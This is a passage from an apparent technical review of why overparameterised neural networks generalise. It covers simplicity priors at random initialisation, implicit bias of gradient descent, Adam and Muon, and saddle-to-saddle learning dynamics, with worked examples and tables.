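Mingard and colleagues then compared the two kinds of network after training on 64 of the 128 strings. When the target rule had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, the σ_w = 1 networks made far fewer errors on the remaining strings than the σ_w = 8 networks. The σ_w = 1 networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks typically learned a more complex one. The difference shrank as the target became more complex. The networks had the same architecture, labels and optimiser and differed only in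 the scale of their starting weights, so this comparison is better evidence that the prior matters than a correlation between probability and simplicity would be.

Mingard and colleagues also tested both kinds of network with a complexity ceiling, which excluded every function above a chosen complexity. When the ceiling was below the target's complexity, learners usually could not fit the training data. The error was lowest when the ceiling equalled the target's complexity. Raising it further made little difference to the σ_w = 1 networks, but the σ_w = 8 networks could do as badly as a learner that chooses functions uniformly at random.

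To apply the complexity ceiling to the networks, Mingard and colleagues trained thousands of them and discarded those whose functions exceeded it. In 10,000 samples, the σ_w = 1 networks never produced a function with complexity much above 70, and the σ_w = 8 networks never produced one much below 70. The error of the σ_w = 1 networks therefore stayed flat for ceilings above about 70, where there were almost no functions to discard.

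Next, Mingard and colleagues tried to predict the outcome of training without using any information about the optimiser. Bayes' rule gives a recipe. If S is the training data, the probability of ending with a function f that fits S should be P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. Functions that do not fit get zero. Averaged over random training sets of m examples, this becomes approximately

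P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m / P(S),

where ε(f) is the share of all inputs that f gets wrong and P(S) is now itself an average. The factor (1 − ε)^m, the likelihood, is the chance that f fits m independent examples. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 16 examples nearly one time in five, but fits 64 only about one time in 850. More data therefore concentrates the probability on accurate functions.

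Nobody can evaluate this for 2^128 functions one by one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity. For each complexity K, they multiplied P(K), measured from random weights, by the average likelihood of the five most accurate functions they could find at that complexity. They compared the result with the complexities of the functions that networks reached from 1,000 random starting points. The prediction matched the main features for three targets of different complexity, several training set sizes and both values of σ_w. Using only the most accurate function at each complexity, or the best 50, changed little.

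This test is fairly coarse because it predicts how complex the selected function will be but not which function it will be, and two functions with the same Lempel-Ziv complexity can have very different errors. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues compared training with the prior function by function and also found close agreement. They labeled 118 of the 128 strings, which left only 1,024 functions that fit the labels. The agreement became much worse when they assumed a smaller scale for the random weights. Both groups used a variant of SGD that trains more often on the examples the network currently gets wrong, because plain SGD often failed to reach zero training error on these small problems.

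### Evidence from images

For images one cannot list all the functions, but one can still estimate P(S), the probability that random weights happen to give every training label correctly. In very wide networks with random weights, the outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint bell-curve distribution, a Gaussian process. This makes P(S) possible to approximate even when it is far too small to measure by sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues put it into a PAC-Bayes bound. Suppose a learner picks among the functions that fit m labels in proportion to their prior probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected error ε satisfies

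−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

With 64 yes/no labels and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the error is 18% if P(S) is 1%. A uniform prior gives every set of 64 labels a probability of 2^−64, which raises the bound to 56%, above the 50% error expected from random guessing.

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied this bound to 10,000 training images sorted into two groups of five classes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a convolutional network had a test error of 2.3% and a bound of 13.4%. On CIFAR-10, the error was 32.0% and the bound was 48.5%, just below the 50% expected from guessing. As they replaced more of the labels with random ones, P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude, and the error and the bound rose together.

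This suggests an answer to part of the puzzle from the random-label experiment. Random labels can be fitted only by memorising functions, which are very improbable under random weights. Such functions can also fit real labels, but so can others that are much more probable.

The calculation depends on the assumed scale of the weights. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used the scale they measured after SGD training, which was about ten times smaller, the bound rose above 50% even for real labels. They suggest that SGD may favour good solutions more strongly than the prior alone would.

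Mingard and colleagues also trained tanh networks on small samples of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error rose when they increased σ_w or added layers, which both push a network further into the chaotic regime. On MNIST images, random networks with larger weights also produced more complex functions. The researchers measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed around the data. They could not calculate the likelihoods for problems of this size, so their argument for images relies on the similarity of these results to those from the seven-bit system. They claim only to explain why overparameterised networks generalise at all, and treat the further gains from tuning and better architectures as a separate question.

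### How the architecture sets the preferred complexity

Tanh and ReLU are two of many activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside units. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared a range of them in *Neural Redshift*. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a grid of points and treated the outputs as an image. In most of these experiments the network had two inputs, so the image was a greyscale picture. They measured its complexity by the average frequency of the sine waves needed to build it, the order of the polynomials needed to build it, and how much Lempel-Ziv compression could shrink it. The three measures agreed closely.

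ReLU networks produced smooth, low-frequency pictures at every depth and weight scale tested. Close relatives of ReLU, such as the GELU function common in language models, were nearly as stable. With tanh, sine and Gaussian units, complexity rose steeply as the weights grew or the network became deeper. Several other components mattered as well:

- Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity near the lowest levels for all activation functions.
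- Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of the size of the weights.
- Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention layers do, raised complexity.
- Width had no effect. A wider network can represent more functions, but its random functions are no more complex.

The last of these is relevant to the paradox of overparameterisation, because capacity grows with width while the complexity of a typical random function stays the same, at least by these measures.

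Teney and colleagues also built a network that, with random weights, produces functions containing all frequencies equally. Gradient descent can train it, but they call it practically useless because it has no preference for any level of complexity. The preference also has to suit the task. On a high-frequency rule based on modular arithmetic, ReLU networks fitted the training data but failed on new inputs, while some networks with tuned sine, tanh or Gaussian units succeeded. Other tuned networks still failed, so the three measures miss something that affects performance on new inputs.

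Most of these networks were small, but one test used GPT-2. Teney and colleagues gave the model random weights, used it to generate 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, and compressed the sequences to measure their complexity. They were simpler than random sequences. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them even simpler, while replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex. The test always used the model's most probable next token, which probably encourages repetition by itself, but that would not explain the differences between activation functions.

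All this work measures simplicity by proxies, which have known faults. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, and it exaggerates differences among the most complex functions. Random weights can also rarely produce a function with a low value, as the 1001 pattern shows. Parity, the rule "answer yes if the number of ones is odd", is short to state, yet in experiments by Mingard and colleagues, networks trained on part of it could do worse than chance on the rest. So the prior contains biases that no general notion of simplicity captures.

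### Whether training forgets its starting point

The prior describes networks before training, and its influence could fade during training. Teney and colleagues tested this by starting gradient descent from weights that produced a complex function, in an architecture that normally produces simple ones. The trained network did not end up with a complex function, so the architecture mattered more than the starting function.

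Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, studied the question systematically. They trained ResNets, convolutional networks with residual connections, on CIFAR-10 and varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5. For each training method they took the average test accuracy at every scale and recorded the difference between the best and the worst. A large spread means that the trained network still depends on where it started. These are the results for a nine-layer network with batches of 128 images:

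| Training method | Spread in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 |
| SGD with a standard, well-tuned recipe | 0.0 |

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. With SGD at the lowest learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest initial weight scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted at least 99.5% of the training labels. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed this gap. A well-tuned recipe with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images removed the gap and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

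Das and colleagues conclude that how much a network forgets its initial weights depends on the accumulated strength of whatever pulls the weights away from their starting scale, not on the number of epochs. In the easiest case, weight decay, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. After many steps, decay alone has multiplied the initial weights by about e^(−λΣη), with the sum running over all steps. Once λΣη reaches 5, this factor is below 1%. The corresponding measure for the noise in SGD is Ση² divided by the batch size, which is why small steps and large batches preserve the influence of the initial weights for so long.

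Good training recipes erase the effect of the initial weight scale, but this is weaker evidence against explanations based on the prior over functions than it first appears, because changing the scale need not change the prior. The ResNets used batch normalisation, which, much like layer normalisation, rescales the values inside the network and so largely cancels the size of the weights that feed into it. Networks that start at scales 0.1 and 2.5 should therefore have nearly the same prior. However, a step of a given size changes large weights proportionally less, and this slower movement may account for much of the 26.5-point spread. In the tanh networks of Mingard and colleagues, which have no normalisation, the initial scale does change the prior, and the ResNet results do not show how long that difference would last under a well-tuned recipe. Preferences that come from the architecture,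 such as from ReLU units or residual connections, could also survive training that erases all effect of the particular starting weights.

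## Which solution gradient descent converges to

When many parameter settings fit the training data exactly, the optimiser determines which of them training reaches. Implicit bias is the part of a learner's inductive bias that comes from the optimiser rather than from an explicit penalty such as weight decay. For a few simple models, one can work out this bias exactly, and it depends on details that do not affect what the model can represent.

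### Linear regression from zero

Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has input (1, 2) and label 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits this example. These pairs form a line through (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5).

Let r = 5 − (w₁ + 2w₂) be the error. With the loss r²/2 and a learning rate of η, one step of gradient descent adds ηr × (1, 2) to the weights. The error affects the length of the step, but the step always lies along (1, 2). If the weights start at zero, they therefore always equal c × (1, 2) for some number c. The error is zero only when c + 4c = 5, so c = 1 and gradient descent converges to (1, 2).

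Of all the pairs that fit, (1, 2) has the smallest Euclidean norm, or length. Every pair on the line has the form (1, 2) + t(2, −1) for some number t. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles, so the squared length of the sum is 5 + 5t², which is smallest when t is zero.

With more examples, each step is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the error on that example. Weights that start at zero therefore stay in the span of the inputs, which is the set of all sums of their multiples. If the data can be fitted, the span contains exactly one solution, the one with the smallest norm. SGD and momentum also add only multiples of the inputs, so they reach the same solution. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that gradient descent from a different starting point reaches the solution nearest to that point. In the example, weights that start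 at (4, −2) end at (5, 0).

### The same model with squared weights

We can instead write each weight as a difference of two squares, w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂², and run gradient descent on the u's and v's. The model still represents the same functions, because any real number is a difference of two squares. If all four parameters start at the same small value α, both weights start at zero.

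Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved this model for every α, assuming infinitesimally small steps, a simplification known as gradient flow. For the single example above the calculation is short:

1. By the chain rule, u₁ grows at the rate 2ru₁ and u₂ at the rate 4ru₂. The v's shrink at matching rates. Each parameter changes in proportion to its own size, so growth is exponential.
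2. Let s be the error accumulated over the course of training. Then u₁ = αe^(2s) and u₂ = αe^(4s), which gives w₁ = α²(e^(4s) − e^(−4s)) and w₂ = α²(e^(8s) − e^(−8s)).
3. If α is tiny, s has to become large before the weights can fit the example, and the terms with negative exponents vanish. What remains is w₁ ≈ α√w₂.
4. As α goes to zero, so does w₁, and w₂ has to account for the whole label. Descent tends to (0, 2.5).

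| Initial value α | w₁ | w₂ | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 | 2.51 |

Among all the pairs that fit, (0, 2.5) has the smallest sum of absolute values, or L1 norm. The data and the representable functions are the same as in plain linear regression, but gradient descent selects a different function. For the new input (1, 0), the plain model predicts 1 and the squared model with a tiny α predicts almost 0.

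Woodworth and colleagues' general theorem covers any number of weights and examples. If gradient flow reaches an exact fit, it is the fit that minimises

Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

Near zero, q(z) behaves like z²/4, so a large α leads to the solution with the least Euclidean norm. Far from zero, q(z) behaves like |z| log |z|, and as α approaches zero the whole expression becomes proportional to the L1 norm.

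The least-L1 and least-Euclidean solutions both fit the training data perfectly. The difference between them matters most when only a few inputs are relevant. If the label depends on r out of d inputs, the least-L1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise well, while the least-Euclidean solution needs on the order of d. With 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, r log d is about 92.

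Woodworth and colleagues showed that gradient descent converges to the fit nearest its starting point, measured in the u's and v's, at the two extremes of α but not in between. To approximate the L1 solution closely, descent on the squared model can require an exponentially small α, whereas choosing the nearest fit would require only a polynomially small one. With cubes or higher powers in place of squares, which corresponds to a deeper network, a polynomially small α is enough for descent too. Small initial values also slow training, because the gradient is zero when all the parameters are zero.

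### Large and small initial weights in wide networks

Networks with nonlinear units have similar regimes. If the initial weights are large, a small relative change in them can fit the data, and the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting point throughout training. Training then amounts to linear regression on fixed features, each of which is the derivative of the output with respect to one parameter at the starting point. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training. In this regime, gradient descent converges to the function that fits the data and is nearest to the initial one, in a norm that depends only on the architecture and the initial weights. Small initial weights produce the rich regime, in which the features change during training.

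Very wide networks are often in the kernel regime, since each of their many weights needs to move only a little, but the regime also depends on the size of the network's initial outputs. For a linear model with k hidden units and initial outputs of typical size σ, Woodworth and colleagues found that the regime depends on σ√k. The model enters the kernel regime if this product grows without limit, even when σ shrinks to zero, and the rich regime if the product goes to zero, however wide the model is.

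Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, worked out which function training selects in the kernel regime for ReLU networks with one input and one wide hidden layer. Suppose a suitable straight line is first subtracted from the labels. Of all the changes to the initial function that would fit these adjusted labels, training makes one close to the change with the least total squared curvature, weighted by a penalty that can vary with x. The difference shrinks as one over the square root of the width. The penalty depends on the distribution of the initial weights and biases. For suitable uniform distributions, it is constant, and the change is a natural cubic spline, the standard smooth curve through a set of points. For normal distributions that both have scale 1, the penalty is 25 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0, so the network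 bends mostly near the origin. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore fit the same points with different curves because their initial weights came from different distributions.

In the rich regime, absolute curvature appears to replace squared curvature, much as the L1 norm replaced the Euclidean norm above. Minimising absolute curvature allows a function to run straight and turn sharply at a few points. The supporting theorem covers infinitely wide networks with a vanishingly small weight penalty. Experiments have found that gradient descent behaves the same way without any penalty.

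Woodworth and colleagues found in experiments with nonlinear networks that standard initial scales lie at the edge of the kernel regime. They suggest this is a compromise, because smaller weights may generalise better but are harder to train. Step size and label noise also matter. Vardi describes results for the linear models in which large steps, or fresh random noise in the labels at each step, lead to sparse solutions in cases where small noiseless steps would lead to the solution with the least Euclidean norm. This fits the finding of Das and colleagues that high learning rates weaken the influence of the initial scale, although their networks were much more complicated.

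### Low-rank matrices

In matrix completion, the training data are some of the entries of an unknown d × d matrix, and the task is to fill in the rest. Writing the estimate as a product W = W₂W₁ of two d × d matrices and running gradient descent on both factors amounts to training a two-layer linear network. The product can equal any d × d matrix, so the factorization doesn't rule out any way of filling in the missing entries.

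The kernel regime favours the fit with the smallest sum of squared entries, which is useless here because it puts a zero in every unobserved position. Gradient descent from small initial weights instead tends towards low-rank matrices, whose rows are all combinations of a few rows. In Woodworth and colleagues' experiments, it recovered such matrices from a fraction of their entries when σ√k was small.

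Researchers first tried to describe this tendency by conjecturing that gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in different directions. A matrix's rank is the number of singular values above zero, so the nuclear norm is to rank what the L1 norm is to the number of non-zero weights. Vardi recounts that researchers proved the conjecture in the special case where the matrices that define the measurements commute, but that later work refuted it in general.

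There is also evidence that gradient descent does not minimize any other norm. Suppose the data give the two off-diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix W as 1 and the bottom-right entry as 0, and leave the top-left entry x free. Any exact fit has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1. But under gradient flow from suitably balanced factors, the determinant of W cannot change sign. If it starts positive, x times the bottom-right entry must stay above the product of the off-diagonal entries, which approaches 1, even as the bottom-right entry approaches 0. So x grows without limit, and every norm of W grows with it, although x = 0 would have fitted the data with a small norm. As this happens, the smaller singular value shrinks towards zero, so W approaches rank one.

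Vardi concludes that the bias is better viewed as a heuristic for minimising rank. For infinitesimal initial weights, theory and experiments link gradient flow to the Greedy Low-Rank Learning algorithm, which raises the rank in stages. Nobody has found an explicit function that descent minimises in this model.

### Maximum margins in classification

Classifiers are usually trained with a loss that never reaches zero, such as the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)). An example's score is its label, +1 or −1, times the model's output, so a positive score means a correct answer. If a linear model can separate the two classes, larger weights always reduce the loss further, so the weights grow without limit, although the predicted class depends only on their direction.

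Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin solution. This solution is the boundary through the origin that separates the classes and is farthest from the nearest training point. After t steps the weights are approximately ŵ log t, where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1.

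An example with a large score contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−score). If two examples have scores of 5 and 10, the first contributes 148 times as much as the second. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary contribute appreciably. The weight vector then points along a combination of those examples with no negative coefficients, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin solution.

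Unlike in regression, the starting point does not affect the limit, and neither does the learning rate if it is small enough. But the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving the distance reached after a thousand steps takes a million steps. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) studied the solutions reached before the limit in linear networks that connect each input to its own chain of weights. According to Vardi's account of this work, if training stops at a fixed loss, even one of 10^−10, a large initial scale can still produce the kernel solution rather than the sparse one the limit theorem predicts.

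Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory explains how the loss can rise while the error falls, because growing weights raise the loss on any image the network still gets wrong. But the experiment is weak evidence that a growing margin improves accuracy. Training error had reached zero by epoch 2,000, and over the next 2,000 epochs held-out error fell only from 8.92% to 8.90%.

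Part of the theorem carries over to deep networks that are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks qualify if they have no residual connections and no biases after the first layer. According to Vardi's summary, once gradient flow has brought the loss low enough, the parameters converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. That point need not be a global or even a local maximum of the margin. The margin is also measured relative to the size of the parameters, and it is often unclear what that implies for the function the network computes.

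### SGD, Adam and Muon

Developers train most large language models with Adam and some recent ones with Muon. Adam divides each parameter's averaged gradient by an estimate of the gradient's recent size, so all parameters move by roughly the same amount. A common simplification of Adam is sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's update to 1.

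*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) analyses sign descent and an idealised Muon on linear regression with weights starting at zero, the same kind of problem as w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. In that example, both entries of the gradient have the same sign, so sign descent keeps the weights equal and ends at w₁ = w₂ = 5/3. The steps have to shrink over time, or the weights will jump back and forth across the solution. Muon reaches the same solution as gradient descent here, because a matrix with one row has only one singular value, and setting it to 1 changes only the step's length.

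| Method | Solution | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on w, or idealised Muon | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 3 | 2 |
| Sign descent on w | (1.67, 1.67) | 2.36 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent on u and v, tiny α | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each solution is the best of all possible fits by one of the three measures.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this pattern to classification with nonlinear networks. Gradient descent with momentum tends towards a maximum margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the parameters, Adam relative to the largest single parameter, and Muon relative to the largest singular value in any weight matrix. As before, the proofs guarantee only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions. They also assume that the learning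 rate decays and that the direction of the parameters converges.

Earlier work had concluded that Adam, like gradient descent, favours the Euclidean margin. The disagreement comes from a tiny constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid division by zero. As the gradients vanish, this constant eventually dominates the denominator, and Adam behaves much like gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out because it is normally negligible over realistic training times. They trained two-layer networks to tell odd from even digits in 2,048 MNIST images, and each optimiser achieved the largest margin by its own measure. This also held for ordinary ReLU units, which the theorems cover only under a further condition that the experiments seemed to violate.

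Solutions with different margins can still make nearly the same predictions. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares predictions directly, using synthetic data in which one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary is bent. It proves that gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network learns a straight boundary, while sign descent learns a bent one. The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified loss and fixed output weights, so it does not strictly address which function training selects among those that fit a finite training set. With 5,000 examples and a standard loss, the boundaries still differed in the same way, but Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher.

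The gap was much larger when the test data broke a pattern in the training data. Vasudeva and colleagues added a red patch to MNIST images of the digit 0 and a green patch to images of 1 and 2, then swapped the colours for the test. Networks trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the test images correctly, and those trained with Adam classified 86% correctly. The SGD networks agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of the images, compared with 84% for the Adam networks, which suggests that SGD learned the simpler rule.

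*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports one experiment in which SGD generalised better than a simplified Muon because it found a simpler solution. The network had seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output channels, with a shared layer in between. The correct output depended only on the number. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. Both optimisers fitted these perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD also gave the right outputs for the other 35. Its shared layer had a rank of about four, the minimum for the task. The shared layer of the network trained with Muon had a much higher effective rank, and that network had apparently memorised each combination separately.

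They found a similar difference in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. On steps of −2, which were not in the training data, the version trained with SGD did nearly as well as on steps of 2, while the version trained with Muon did poorly.

These results seem to conflict with those of Vasudeva and colleagues, but a third experiment may explain why. Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that gave away the digit, and tested the networks on images without the pixel. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright. In their account, SGD learns the strongest feature first, while Muon learns all features at the same rate. Learning the strongest feature first helps when that feature is the digit itself, but hurts when it is the pixel, because the test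 images lack it.

### What carries over to deep networks

The exact results above are for models whose output is a linear function of the input. With squared loss, they do not extend even to a single ReLU unit. Vardi reports a proof that, when such a unit is trained from zero, there is no non-trivial function of the weights that gradient flow minimises on every dataset. The solution's Euclidean norm is still at most twice the smallest possible, so the norm remains a rough guide. The low-rank tendency does not automatically carry over either, because gradient flow does not generally minimise the rank of the weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss on small datasets.

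*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the few positive results. It covers two-layer networks trained from vanishingly small initial weights on mutually orthogonal inputs. Earlier work had shown that such networks reach the fit with the smallest parameter norm if their width is exponential in the number of examples, but usually miss it if they are narrower. Town and colleagues proved that the narrower networks still reach a fit whose norm is within a constant factor of the minimum.

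Almost none of these theorems apply to residual networks and transformers, because their architectures are usually not homogeneous, and training uses finite steps and stops long before any limit. Claims that SGD finds minimum-norm, maximum-margin or low-rank solutions in such networks are therefore extrapolations. The comparisons between optimisers show that the choice of optimiser can change which function is learned in real nonlinear networks, including a small transformer, but they used tasks designed to expose a difference. Dragutinović and colleagues did not test large models, and note that comparing against SGD at that scale would be difficult because SGD training is too unstable.

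## The order in which training learns patterns

Most training runs end when the loss is low enough or the computing budget runs out, long before they reach the limits that end-point theorems describe. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, point out that the final network lacks any pattern that has not emerged by then, so the initial weights and the depth can change the selected function by delaying when patterns emerge.

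The order can matter even in a run that reaches zero error. Gradient descent learns from errors, so if the first pattern learned gives the right answer on every training example, little error remains for learning a second. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case in which each of several features in the training data predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simplest feature. Their test accuracy stayed perfect when all the other features were scrambled, but fell to chance when the simplest one was scrambled. This happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

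### Strong directions before weak ones

The clearest account of the order in which training learns patterns comes from linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their layers. A two-layer linear network can represent only linear maps, like a single weight matrix, but it learns patterns in a different order than the single matrix does.

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the target map multiplies one input direction by 3 and another by 1. For either direction, let s be the target factor and a the factor by which the network currently multiplies it. If the two layers contribute equally, then a = w², where w is the weight in each layer. Under gradient flow,

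da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This is the two-layer case of a growth equation that Rawal and DeWeese give for any depth. The term s − a is the remaining error. The factor 2a appears because the gradient for each layer's weight is proportional to the weight in the other layer, so a direction with tiny weights learns slowly however large its error is. At first, a grows exponentially at the rate 2s, three times as fast for the strong direction as for the weak one. The full solution is

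a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

where a₀ is the starting value. If every weight starts at 0.001, then a₀ is one millionth, and training proceeds as follows. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

| Time | Strong direction (target 3) | Weak direction (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
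| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A run that stops at time 5 has removed 90% of the loss but learned only 2% of the weak direction. With a single layer, the equation would be da/dt = s − a, and both directions would be 63% complete at time 1. The second layer therefore causes the delay between them. The squared weights that led gradient descent to sparse solutions in linear regression also grow multiplicatively.

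The equation assumes that the weights already line up with the two directions. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) proves that small random weights approximately line up this way during training. If the weights start at a typical size ε, by the time those along the strongest direction reach a size of order 1, the rest have reached only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. In the example, this is 0.001^(2/3), or 0.01.

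### Saddle-to-saddle dynamics

In the table, the loss falls to about 0.5, stays there, and then falls again. During the plateau, the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss would decrease in some directions. Training from small weights also begins near a saddle point, the origin, where all weights are zero.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham explain where the later saddles come from. When a network with one hidden unit has been trained until it can improve no further, adding a second unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero leaves the output unchanged. The gradient for the new unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, and vice versa, so both gradients are zero. The larger network is therefore stuck where the smaller one was, even though it could fit the data better by using its second unit. In practice, training passes close to such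 a point and slows down because the gradient there is tiny.

Between saddles, a wide network can continue to act like a narrow one. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so under gradient flow they stay identical and do the work of one. In ReLU networks the same is true of units whose weights are positive multiples of each other. The effective width is the number of units the network would need if it merged or removed such redundant ones. Training then repeats a cycle:

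1. Near a saddle with effective width h, the unused weights are small and grow at different rates.
2. The fastest-growing weights become large while the others are still negligible, so the network gains about one effective unit.
3. The loss drops quickly until the network approaches the best it can do with h + 1 units. If that does not fit the data, this point is usually another saddle.

Simplicity here means a small number of effective units. In a linear network, this number is the rank of the map the network computes. In a ReLU network, it is the number of kinks in the function; in a convolutional network, the number of kernels (small filters that slide across an image); and in a transformer layer, the number of attention heads.

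In linear networks, the growth rates differ because some directions in the data are stronger than others. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention layer, they differ because of the starting weights. The simplest equation with this behaviour is dv/dt = v², in which larger values grow disproportionately fast. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, by time 99 the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.04.

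Zhang, Saxe and Latham used this distinction to predict how changes to the network and the data would affect the plateaus, and their predictions matched simulations. Adding units had little effect on linear networks but shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, because the largest random starting values are closer together when there are more of them. When all directions in the data were made equally strong, linear networks lost every plateau except the first, while linear self-attention kept its later plateaus.

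The paper's results on where the saddles are and on redundant units staying redundant hold for networks of any depth. Its analysis of how training moves from one saddle to the next covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. For deeper networks, the paper gives simulations and a conjecture.

### Proofs for ReLU and deeper networks

Town and colleagues gave the first rigorous proof of the whole sequence for ReLU networks, in the same two-layer, orthogonal-input setting as their result on parameter norms. In the limit of vanishing initial weights, a single neuron jumps from zero to its final value at each step. That neuron fits all the remaining examples that activate it and whose labels match its sign, then stays fixed. A short algorithm computes the order and times of the jumps from the data and the initial weights. When they trained a network of six neurons on 64 examples, the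 loss dropped at the predicted times. But inputs can be mutually orthogonal only if there are no more examples than input dimensions, which rules out most real datasets.

For deeper networks, the proofs mainly cover the escape from the saddle at the origin. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) shows that, along the direction in which a deep ReLU network can escape fastest, the weight matrices of the later layers are close to rank one. The bound on a matrix's second-largest singular value, relative to its largest, is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the layer's position, so it halves only when the position increases 16-fold. Early layers can have a higher rank, and the paper gives a dataset for which the first layer has rank two. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that later saddles follow a similar pattern.

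Rawal and DeWeese calculated that, for smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU, the time the first escape takes depends on how many layers start with small weights. Suppose the first r layers start at scale ε and the others at scale 1. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 barely affects the escape time if r = 1, but multiplies it by roughly 1.5 if r = 2, 10 if r = 3 and 100 if r = 4.

They also show that a sudden drop in loss does not always correspond to a single pattern. In their setting, the network has one output and the target is a sum of several nonlinear features. Near the origin, the network responds only to the part of the target that is linear in the inputs. All the features contribute to this part, so the network starts to learn them together, in proportions set by the target and the data.

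In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) studied later saddles in ReLU-type networks of any depth. They proved that near a saddle where some neurons have weights close to zero, those weights stay small for a long time while settling into particular directions. In their experiments, training then moved to another saddle of the same kind. They write that proving this pattern continues throughout training in deep networks is still an open problem.

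### Early experiments on image classifiers

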